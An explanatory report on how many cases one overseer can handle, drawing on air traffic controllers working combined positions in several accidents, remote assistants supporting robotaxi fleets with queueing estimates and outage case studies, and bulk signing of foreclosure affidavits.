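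California already requires slightly more than the federal total. In 2018 it raised its nursing home minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours, of which nurse aides must provide at least 2.4. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California nursing homes with those in neighbouring states and found that total staffing rose by 4.8 percent. Even so, only about 90 percent of homes met the new total and 70 percent met the minimum for aides. In 2021, 39 states had a minimum of their own, and the federal repeal leaves these in place.

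## Air traffic controllers who work alone or combine positions

One air traffic controller may do the work of two or three, even when colleagues are in the building. Towers and radar rooms divide their work into *positions*, and supervisors can combine several under one controller when traffic is light. A rule that counts the controllers on duty doesn't measure how many aircraft each is handling at a given moment.

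In a tower, the local controller is responsible for the runway and clears aircraft to take off and land. The ground controller directs aircraft and vehicles moving around the rest of the airfield. Some airports have further positions, such as one for helicopters. Radar controllers use screens to follow and guide aircraft farther away. In a radar room, two people may share one area. One talks to pilots while the other plans ahead and looks for aircraft that could come too close to each other.

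Combining positions frees people for breaks and can also make the work easier. Some controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport preferred to handle helicopters and airplanes together because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. Controllers there also saw advantages in splitting the positions, because a second person watched the traffic and each frequency had fewer calls.

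The shift supervisor normally decides when to split positions, and a controller can ask for a split. Both have to notice that traffic is building. A controller who is already struggling may be too busy to ask, and handing over part of the traffic also takes a moment's attention.

### Überlingen, 2002

Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident bureau BFU, describes how this happened.

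Three controllers used to work the night shift in Zurich. Two stayed at their workstations while the third took a break, and by unofficial custom the break was long when traffic was light. When staff ran short, the company cut the night shift to two, but controllers kept taking the long break, which left one controller working alone. Management knew about this and tolerated it for years.

The second controller went to rest about twenty minutes before the collision. The remaining controller had to talk to pilots, plan the traffic and take on some of the supervisor's duties. An assistant was in the room but had no training to control aircraft. The resting controller was out of earshot, so anyone who wanted that controller's help had to telephone.

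Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus was about to approach Friedrichshafen, a small airport that Zurich also served. To handle it, the remaining controller opened a second workstation with its own frequency and a radar picture at a different scale. He had to move between the two workstations to talk to the aircraft. Zurich's manual called for undivided attention to an aircraft on approach, so under its rules the situation needed at least two controllers.

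Technicians were also working on the equipment. They had put the radar system into a reduced mode without the visual collision warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before impact. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup failed. While the controller was trying to reach Friedrichshafen, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich, without success.

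The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance devices told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to descend against the device's instruction. It also blamed unclear international rules on how pilots should use these devices, and a company that didn't keep all open workstations staffed at night or stop controllers from working alone. A second controller at the screens might well have seen the conflict, but the first might well have seen it too if the alarm or telephone had been working.

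Zurich's written rules allowed a controller to work alone by day only if a supervisor checked the traffic frequently and help was available in time. Swiss authorities had questioned even this after two dangerously close encounters between aircraft while controllers worked alone by day. The rules did not protect the night shift, when the lone controller was also acting as supervisor.

### Lexington, 2006

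On August 27, 2006, Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. One controller was on duty, handling both the tower and the radar. A year earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told managers that night shifts at such facilities should have two controllers.

The FAA gave that guidance by word of mouth, after a lone controller at Raleigh-Durham cleared one aircraft to descend into the path of another. The manager at Lexington followed it for a while, until he no longer had enough staff. Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007) reports that the manager wrote, nine months before the Lexington crash, that staffing rarely allowed a second controller at night. The FAA hired four controllers for Lexington in the six months after the crash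 and two more later.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the accident mainly to the pilots, who chatted as they taxied and missed the available signs that they were on the wrong runway. The board also faulted the FAA for not requiring a specific clearance to cross each runway. It could not determine whether having only one controller contributed.

The controller who cleared the Comair flight for take-off was not overloaded. Only two other airliners had left in the previous few minutes. After clearing the flight, he turned to an administrative task that could have waited. He was probably tired, and he didn't routinely watch take-offs. The head of the air traffic part of the investigation reported in a presentation to the board (Hall, 2007, *Air Traffic Control*) that no radar duty had interfered with his tower duties for that flight. But the board found that he had been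 paying more attention to radar than to the tower while the aircraft waited at the wrong runway.

Investigators also doubted that a second controller would have been looking out of the window, because they thought that person would have been downstairs at the radar. But the FAA's guidance let managers move the radar work up to the tower, provided that the radar controller moved too. A second person would then have been in the room, though perhaps facing a screen.

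The guidance required a set number of controllers, and an audit after the crash found problems with both compliance and effectiveness. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Staffing at FAA's Combined Radar Approach Control and Tower* (2007) sampled 2,100 midnight shifts at 15 facilities and found that 234 of them, or 11 percent, had only one controller. Duluth, Minnesota, accounted for 133 of those shifts. Without Duluth, the share falls to about 5 percent.

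Position logs from several facilities showed that when two controllers were on duty at night, they routinely combined all the positions and took turns working and resting. The facilities scheduled the required number of people, but only one worked at a time. This was essentially the arrangement in Zurich at the time of the Überlingen collision four years earlier.

In November 2006 the FAA put in writing its policy that managers had to keep tower and radar work separate "to the maximum extent possible", except in emergencies or unforeseen circumstances. They could still combine all positions for short meal or toilet breaks when traffic was very light at night. This policy comes closer to regulating what each controller does, though a manager with too few staff could argue that separation was not possible.

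### Washington, 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people. One controller was working the local and helicopter control positions together, with a second controller assisting. Other staff were available to split the positions. The tower was below its target staffing level, but the NTSB found that enough people were present that evening and that a shortage was not the reason the positions were combined.

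In the 20 minutes before the collision, the local controller was handling between seven and twelve aircraft. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for the combined positions to be split, but then a helicopter left. He said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived.

Traffic rose again shortly before the collision, to five helicopters and seven airplanes. That was two more airplanes than at the earlier peak but the same number of helicopters, so a threshold that counted only helicopters gave no warning. The controller and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds. Splitting the positions would have left seven aircraft with the local controller and five with a colleague.

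The supervisor saw no need to split the positions. He recalled only one helicopter at a time. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and Homendy reports that he was probably less alert by then. Under their union contract, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the contract does not cover supervisors. The tower's procedures listed hours when the helicopter position should normally be separate, but left the decision to the supervisor. Since June 2024, supervisors had not had to record why they combined the positions, and investigators could not find out why the positions were combined that day.

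The NTSB concluded that traffic was too heavy and complex for one controller to work both positions, and that combining them had harmed his performance. It was less certain that splitting the positions would have prevented the collision, saying only that the helicopter crew might have received an earlier and better warning. The assistant should also have been watching the sky in the final two minutes, but was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

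Much else went wrong. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach to one of the runways, and controllers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The helicopter crew twice said they had the airplane in sight. They missed part of a crucial instruction because someone on board pressed a microphone switch during the transmission. When the collision alarm sounded, the controller did not give either crew the standard safety alert, which could have averted the collision. The FAA also had data on repeated close encounters near the airport but did not act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

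The board recommended limits on how long supervisors may work without relief, and a tool to help them judge risk. It also asked the FAA to study whether all aircraft should use one frequency when the tower combines the two positions. Pilots might then hear more of the traffic around them, but more pilots would compete to speak.

### LaGuardia, 2026

Investigators are still examining a more recent collision. At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died, and the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) reports that 39 people were taken to hospital.

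Two controllers were in the tower. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, citing the board's preliminary findings, reports that one was handling both the ground and local frequencies because of another emergency. The controller cleared the truck to cross the runway, then repeatedly told it to stop. A firefighter heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not know whom it was meant for, according to an AP report published by PBS (2026). The tower's warning system gave no alert because the fire trucks lacked the transponders it needed to track them reliably.

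After a 1997 collision at LaGuardia, when one controller was working every position, the airport adopted a rule against combining local and ground control before midnight. A 2023 version, still current in 2026, also barred consolidation during the first 90 minutes of a shift, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026). The later accident happened before midnight, but the preliminary findings do not establish whether the two controllers' division of work broke the rule.

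In August, the FAA determined that two other controllers had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026). This finding does not establish that their absence contributed to the crash, and the NTSB has not reached a conclusion about staffing. Two days after the accident, Homendy described the tower as a heavy workload environment and warned against blaming the controllers for distraction, according to Michigan Public (2026).

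### Errors in heavy and light traffic

Heavy traffic makes errors more likely because a controller has to remember where each aircraft is, predict where it will be next, and talk to its pilots. Each call draws attention away from the other aircraft. Under pressure, people also choose responses that take less thought. Homendy suggests this is why the Washington controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the airplane instead of working out and issuing a full safety alert.

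Studies have found that many controller errors happen in light or moderate traffic, but this doesn't mean that light traffic is more dangerous. Suppose traffic is light for 80 percent of working hours, and a controller is twice as likely to make an error in a busy hour as in a quiet one. Two-thirds of the errors will still occur in quiet hours, because quiet hours are four times as common.

Quiet hours carry their own risks. The BFU thought that a lone controller on a normal night in Zurich was more likely to lose track of the situation from having too little to do than from having too much. Long watches also dull attention, as they do in other monitoring work. After more than 90 minutes on the task in a simulated control room, people took longer to notice complex problems, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same height.

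Adding a second controller may not help much with a problem that develops quickly. Homendy cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to notice abnormal events, depending on the event. At Lexington, the aircraft hit the bank beyond the end of the runway exactly two minutes after it stopped at the wrong runway. A controller with no other duties would have had a fair chance of noticing in time, but might still have noticed too late.

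### What accidents can't show about risk

The accidents show how combined positions can contribute to a disaster, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires knowing how many hours controllers work combined positions without an accident, and how much traffic they handle in those hours.

Even if solo staffing made no difference to safety and an accident were equally likely on any midnight shift, the chance of its happening on a shift with one controller would be about one in nine, based on the Lexington audit's figures. The auditors' estimate of solo staffing across all 62 comparable facilities was very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 22 percent of shifts. It also counted people on duty, so it missed the hours when two controllers were present but only one was working.

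Even a complete count of hours can mislead, because supervisors combine positions mostly when traffic is light. In the invented figures below, combining positions doubles the error rate at each level of traffic.

| | Hours | Serious errors | Errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, combined | 90,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Light traffic, separate | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Heavy traffic, combined | 10,000 | 6 | 60 |
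| Heavy traffic, separate | 80,000 | 24 | 30 |
| All traffic, combined | 100,000 | 15 | 15 |
| All traffic, separate | 100,000 | 25 | 25 |

A fair test of whether combining positions affects safety would compare hours with similar traffic, and preferably similar weather, time of day and controller experience. The last two rows don't do this, so they can't show that combining positions made flying safer. Towers already log which positions are open and who is working them, so the FAA could match those logs with traffic and error records. It would have to include errors that caused no harm, since there are too few collisions to compare.

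### How short of controllers is the United States?

A staff shortage gives managers a reason to keep positions combined for longer. According to Aerospace America, a 2025 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government, raised the concern that with fewer staff, one controller may work a combined position when it would be safer to have help. The other danger is fatigue from overtime.

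The size of the shortage is disputed. According to Flying, the review gives a target of between 12,200 and 14,600 controllers, so the FAA's 2025 total of 13,164, which includes trainees, could be adequate or well short. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), puts the shortage at about 3,800 and rejects the review's staffing model, which it blames for the crisis. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) compares the FAA's older models with one the agency developed with the union, which would raise the targets considerably. The union has an interest in higher targets, and the government in lower ones.

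For a particular tower, the national total matters less than how controllers are distributed. By 2024, nearly a third of facilities were at least 10 percent below their staffing targets, and about 22 percent were at least 15 percent below, according to Shepardson. But Heckman (2025) reports that 30 percent of facilities were overstaffed, and that about 1,700 people worked at facilities with more than 115 percent of their target. Some could move to understaffed facilities, but they would have to qualify again for the new airspace.

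Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it had planned to hire. The National Academies' *Actions from Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* (2025) attributes the shortages to past hiring limits and poorly distributed staff, made worse by inefficient shift schedules. Nineteen of the largest facilities have 15 percent fewer people than they need, according to Georgia Tech (2025), where one of the report's committee members works.

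More hiring would have helped Lexington, but Washington already had people available to split the positions, and in Zurich the second controller was on duty but resting. Washington and Zurich needed rules on when to split positions and how to cover breaks, as well as enough staff to follow them.

### One controller for several airports

Remote towers let one controller handle more than one airport at a time. Cameras and microphones send video and sound from an airfield to a distant control centre, where the controller works from screens. Sweden opened the first in 2015, with controllers in Sundsvall handling Örnsköldsvik airport. Norway has moved control of several small airports to a centre in Bodø.

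Moving controllers to another building saves little labour if each airport still needs its own controller. Much of the potential saving comes from having one controller cover several quiet airports at once. SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, developed a system for one controller to cover two low-traffic airports, and later a system for up to three.

Limiting how many airports a controller covers doesn't limit how many aircraft need attention at once. Suppose a controller covers three airports, and each needs close attention for 15 minutes an hour at unrelated times. At least two airports will need attention simultaneously about 16 percent of the time. If the controller covered only two airports, the figure would be about 6 percent. Airlines can space out their scheduled flights, but an ambulance helicopter can't wait for a gap. A safe limit therefore also has to cover simultaneous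 aircraft movements, and a second controller must be close enough to take over an airport quickly.

The Zurich controller faced a similar problem when he had to handle Friedrichshafen alongside the upper airspace because of the late Airbus. A remote centre can avoid some of his difficulties by combining its airports at one well-designed workstation, but its controller still has to remember which runways, weather and traffic belong to which airport.

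Simulator trials can test whether controllers manage planned traffic and a few staged emergencies while working alone or combining positions, but they are a poor way to measure the risk of a rare accident. If controllers completed 300 simulated hours without a serious error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as one every 100 hours, which is far too high for an airport that is open all year.

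## Remote operators who watch fleets of vehicles

In February 2026 Waymo, a US robotaxi company, told Congress that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 driverless cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. An assistant can cover far more cars than a remote tower controller could cover airports, because assistants don't watch the cars and act only when one requests help. The ratio means little unless we also know how often cars request help and how long each request takes.

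### Driving, answering and watching

"Remote operation" can mean three jobs. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes a vehicle from a distance, one vehicle at a time. In *remote assistance*, the vehicle drives itself, but it can request advice from a person, for example on whether to go around an obstacle. In *continuous monitoring*, a person watches several vehicles and has to notice trouble without a request from the vehicle.

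Most US companies offer only assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants respond to specific requests and that the car can reject their advice. Seven companies described their methods in letters to Senator Edward Markey (2026), and only Tesla said its operators may drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo had a tool that could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

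A ratio of cars to operators that suits assistance can be unworkable for monitoring. Someone who monitors three cars can give each one 20 seconds of every minute. With 43 cars, each gets 1.4 seconds, and the operator also has to stay alert through long uneventful spells. An operator who answers requests for help from 43 cars might have plenty of time for each request if the cars seldom need help.

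Remote assistants can still cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The ratios companies disclose

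Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30 percent of the time, with 15 cars at the lower rate, and 80 percent, with 20 cars at the higher rate.

| | Date | Vehicles per person | What the figure counts |
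|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars per remote assistant |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by assistants on duty |
| Chinese trial guidelines | November 2023 | At most 3 | Driverless taxis per remote safety operator |

Waymo's figure is rough. Some of its 3,000 cars were presumably charging or parked, so each assistant had fewer than 43 on the road. But the 70 assistants include a team that deals with collisions and the police, which leaves fewer people for ordinary requests. With 70 people on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, each ride gets about 1.8 minutes of assistant time, including the time assistants spend waiting.

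Waymo treats its ratio as confidential, even though anyone can calculate it. The company withheld the ratio from Markey in the same letter that included both numbers. Two weeks later it declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene, which would be much more useful to know than the ratio.

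Waymo's fleet has since grown by about half, to 4,488 vehicles in late November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep the February ratio. It told Markey that requests per mile were falling and that it would adjust staffing accordingly, so the ratio of vehicles to assistants may well have risen.

In China, Pony.ai executive Wang Haojun has called the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to operating driverless cars at scale, according to LongPort, an investor news service. In prepared remarks for the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer reported more than 1,700 robotaxis and said that remote assistants give only high-level guidance. They did not give the number of assistants.

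### What the rules require

China is unusual in specifying a ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Its Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained staff on board most autonomous commercial vehicles but let driverless taxis rely on remote monitoring. They call for at least one remote operator per three vehicles. If all of Pony.ai's 1,700 cars were on Chinese roads at once, the company would need 567 operators on duty, compared with 40 at Waymo's ratio.

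It is less clear how many fleets the Chinese limit applies to. The guidelines are a trial version and cover vehicles with national product approval, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Pilot fleets without that approval may come under local rules instead.

Germany sets no fixed number of vehicles per technical supervisor, and Japan has no fixed national ratio either. Japan has licensed driverless services since 2023 and requires someone to supervise them on board or remotely. In earlier guidelines for driverless services in limited areas, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) aimed for passengers to be as safe as with a driver on board. It did not specify how many vehicles one person could cover while meeting that aim.

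California regulates the training of remote operators and requires companies to report each stop of 120 seconds or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. These reports are a better guide than headcount to whether help arrives in time, but Waymo normally claims that its data is confidential. The state sets no maximum number of cars per assistant, and there are no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced a bill that would cover the operators' location and qualifications, communication delays and reporting, but the announcement did not mention a workload cap.

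In the US, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at once, so a company has to ask before it raises the ratio. Drones have less time to wait for help than cars do, because hovering drains the battery.

### From fan-out to queues

The usual formula for fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, is

fan-out = (time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

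If each car needs help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, a car runs for 58 minutes between interventions, so the fan-out is 58 ÷ 2 + 1, or 30. While the operator helps one car, the other 29 run unaided, and the next one needs help just as the operator becomes free.

Real requests don't arrive in such an orderly way. A standard queueing model, known as M/M/1, assumes that they arrive at random and shows how long they then have to wait. With 20 cars, the operator gets 20 requests an hour and can handle 30, so is busy 67 percent of the time. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is

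W = busy share ÷ (requests handled per hour − requests received per hour)

which is 0.67 ÷ 10 hours, or 4 minutes.

| Cars | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 cars to 20 adds three minutes to the average wait, and going from 25 to 28 adds eighteen. Some waits are much longer than the average. With 20 cars, about one request in eight waits more than ten minutes, even though the operator is idle a third of the time. A company that staffed for the fan-out of 30 would leave its operators no idle time.

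Now suppose a storm or power cut triples the rate of requests. The 20 cars send 60 an hour, the operator can still handle only 30, and the backlog grows by one every two minutes. It stops growing once about half the fleet is standing still, because waiting cars don't send new requests.

The M/M/1 model leaves out this limit at normal times too, so it overstates the wait somewhat. If waiting cars send no further requests, the average wait is about two and a half minutes with 20 cars and settles at about seven minutes with 30. The model also assumes that a single operator takes requests in order, with no time lost between them, and that a few requests take much longer than the rest. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average wait in the table would halve. Having operators share one queue would shorten it further. The model's most important assumption is that cars need help independently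 of one another.

The two-minute figure is only an illustration, and Waymo says its exchanges typically last seconds. If a request took 20 seconds and each car sent one an hour, the fan-out would be 180, so a ratio of 43 cars per assistant is not alarming in itself.

The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand each new situation. Cummings and Mitchell found a 36 percent loss of capacity, which would reduce a fan-out of 30 vehicles per operator to about 19. Neither their study nor the ROADS study of remote control at road works tested a surge of requests for help from a whole city.

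### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

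According to Waymo (2026), a later filing with California's utilities regulator, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times.

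More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. First responders who called the company had to wait, in one case for almost an hour.

These events fit the queueing model's prediction about a surge, but they don't test it precisely, because Waymo hasn't said how many requests came in per minute or how many assistants were free to answer them. Waymo also points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the mobile phone network was also down, which could have delayed answers even if enough assistants were available.

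A large pool of assistants may not help in a blackout. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, 70 assistants who each take one minute per request can answer 70 requests a minute. If each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation every time, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute. Sharing assistants helps when cars need them at different times, but in a blackout all the cars may need them at once.

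Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers one car's request may achieve nothing until a colleague moves the car in front. Each stopped car also adds to the congestion, which can lead to more requests.

During the blackout, according to Waymo's own filing, cars that had asked for confirmation waited until an assistant answered. For those cars, which waited in the middle of the road, the assistant was what Baum and Laux call a gate, although companies usually describe remote assistants as optional advisers to a car that can manage alone.

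Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and is adjusting them to its present scale. This may be reasonable if the assistants nearly always approved what the car already planned to do. But Waymo hasn't said how many of the 7,000 crossings a person confirmed, or how often an assistant told a car to wait. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a useless check or a useful one that it could no longer staff.

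Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, cut phone links and block roads all at once, so a fix for dark traffic lights would solve only part of the problem.

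### Wuhan and the November floods

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026), out of more than 1,000 operating in the city (Tech Brew). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

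The police blamed a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University quoted in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system. If so, the cause differed from the one in San Francisco, where Waymo's assistants had more requests than they could answer. Baidu's operators may have been unable to reach the cars at all, in which case even one operator per car would not have helped.

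More staff could still have helped the passengers. One told Wang that his calls to customer service went unanswered while his car stood on an elevated road. After half an hour, he got an automated message about a "network issue". Counting only the people who help the cars leaves out the staff who answer phones and drive out to stranded vehicles, and a fleet-wide failure strains all of them at once. The Next Web (2026) reports that such a failure can create hundreds of hazards, whereas a human driver who falls ill creates only one.

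China responded by suspending new permits for highly automated vehicles and telling local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension temporarily keeps fleets from outgrowing their support staff, but it doesn't make existing cars better at operating without a connection. Some companies do design for this. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Pony.ai says its cars can drive normally with no network at all.

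On November 18, 2026, Waymo faced another citywide disruption when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Taking cars off the road early is one of the few ways to lower the ratio quickly, because new assistants take time to train. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it routinely monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. However, a blackout gives less warning than a storm, and a company can't immediately withdraw cars that are carrying passengers.

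### When better cars justify a higher ratio

The argument for letting ratios rise is strong in principle. In the earlier example, halving how often each car needs help doubles the fan-out from 30 to 60. Under a fixed limit of three cars per person, a company would need just as many people however good its cars became, which could slow the spread of cars that are safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers.

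The crash record is good evidence that the cars drive well with the support they had during those miles. It can't show how much support they need, because Waymo hasn't published results at different ratios. A stopped car that delays an ambulance may also never appear in crash statistics.

Most of the evidence that cars need less help comes from the companies. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and 6 percent now. This suggests that the cars have got much better at passing obstacles, but a falling share doesn't show that total requests have fallen. Waymo says its requests per mile have dropped, which is more relevant, but it gives no figures.

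Software improvements tend to remove the easy requests first, so the remaining ones may be harder and can take longer. If each of 20 cars needs help every two hours instead of every hour, but each request takes six minutes instead of two, the operator goes from being busy 67 percent of the time to 100 percent. Waymo and Motional assess their remote assistants partly on how quickly they deal with requests, which could encourage hasty answers to difficult questions. Waymo also measures whether the answers are correct.

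A car can also fail without asking for help. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's recalls later that month concerned cars that had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car may send no request, and an assistant who only answers requests has no reason to look. Such a car would lower the request rate and make a higher ratio look justified.

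## Insurance doctors and affidavit signers who approve in bulk

A remote assistant may need only a few seconds to tell a driverless car that it can pass a parked van. Foreclosure affidavits and medical denials should take longer, because the signer is supposed to know or judge the facts of each case. In two US scandals, testimony and company records showed roughly how much time signers had per case.

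### Ten thousand documents a month

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose, that is, to take a home because the borrower has stopped paying. The lender can win without a trial, through *summary judgment*, if no important fact is in dispute. The lender proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement under oath by someone with personal knowledge of the facts. The affidavit replaces a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could question in court, so its value depends on what the signer knows.

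Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which handled foreclosures on home loans. In *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken for a Florida case, he estimated that his staff brought him 10,000 documents a month. Six months later, in *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken for a Maine case, he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day. The documents included deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month and did nothing else, he had 60 seconds per document at 10,000 a month, or 72 seconds at 400 a day.

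Stephan guessed that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 96 of them would fill an eight-hour day. His guess could be right only if these affidavits were a small part of the 400 documents he signed each day and the rest took him much less time.

He testified that he compared the amounts owed with GMAC's computer system and checked the due date, the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything besides the figures and dates was true. The Maine affidavit stated that he had custody of the loan records and that a true copy of the loan note was attached. Neither he nor anyone else in his department checked that the attachments were there. Notaries, who were supposed to watch him sign, certified his signature afterwards, sometimes the next day.

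Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits and supplied the figures. Stephan's staff printed them and stamped his name on them, but did not verify the facts because they trusted the lawyers. Stephan said in Florida that he took the documents at face value and treated them as already checked by his staff. The judge then relied on Stephan's oath.

Stephan could catch only some errors by checking the figures. He didn't know how GMAC recorded payments or kept the records accurate. If a clerk had credited a payment to the wrong loan, the affidavit and the computer would have shown the same wrong balance. With more time, Stephan could have found a missing attachment, but he would still have approved that balance.

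Unlike the CVS pharmacists, Stephan was not paid by volume. The lawyers kept sending requests, and none of the 14 people under him had the authority to sign. GMAC could therefore process more documents by adding support staff, without adding time for the one step that required personal knowledge.

### False affidavits and real debts

After Stephan's testimony attracted national attention in 2010, GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The practice became known as *robo-signing*.

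GMAC called its signing of unread affidavits a procedural error. In a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said its review so far had found no false statements about loan balances, missed payments or the validity of the loans. This may well have been true of most cases, since an affidavit can be accurate even if nobody read it. But a company can't find errors in its own computer records by checking its affidavits against them.

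Other investigators did find problems. Connecticut's attorney general confirmed that some defective documents had been filed in the state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*. ProPublica's *Internal Doc Reveals GMAC Filed False Document in Bid to Foreclose* (2011) describes a false mortgage assignment, a document that transfers a mortgage from one company to another. A review of New York court records found hundreds of similar assignments that GMAC and other companies had filed in the name of the lender Ameriquest. A false assignment could let a company foreclose without proof that it owned the loan, even if the borrower was behind on payments.

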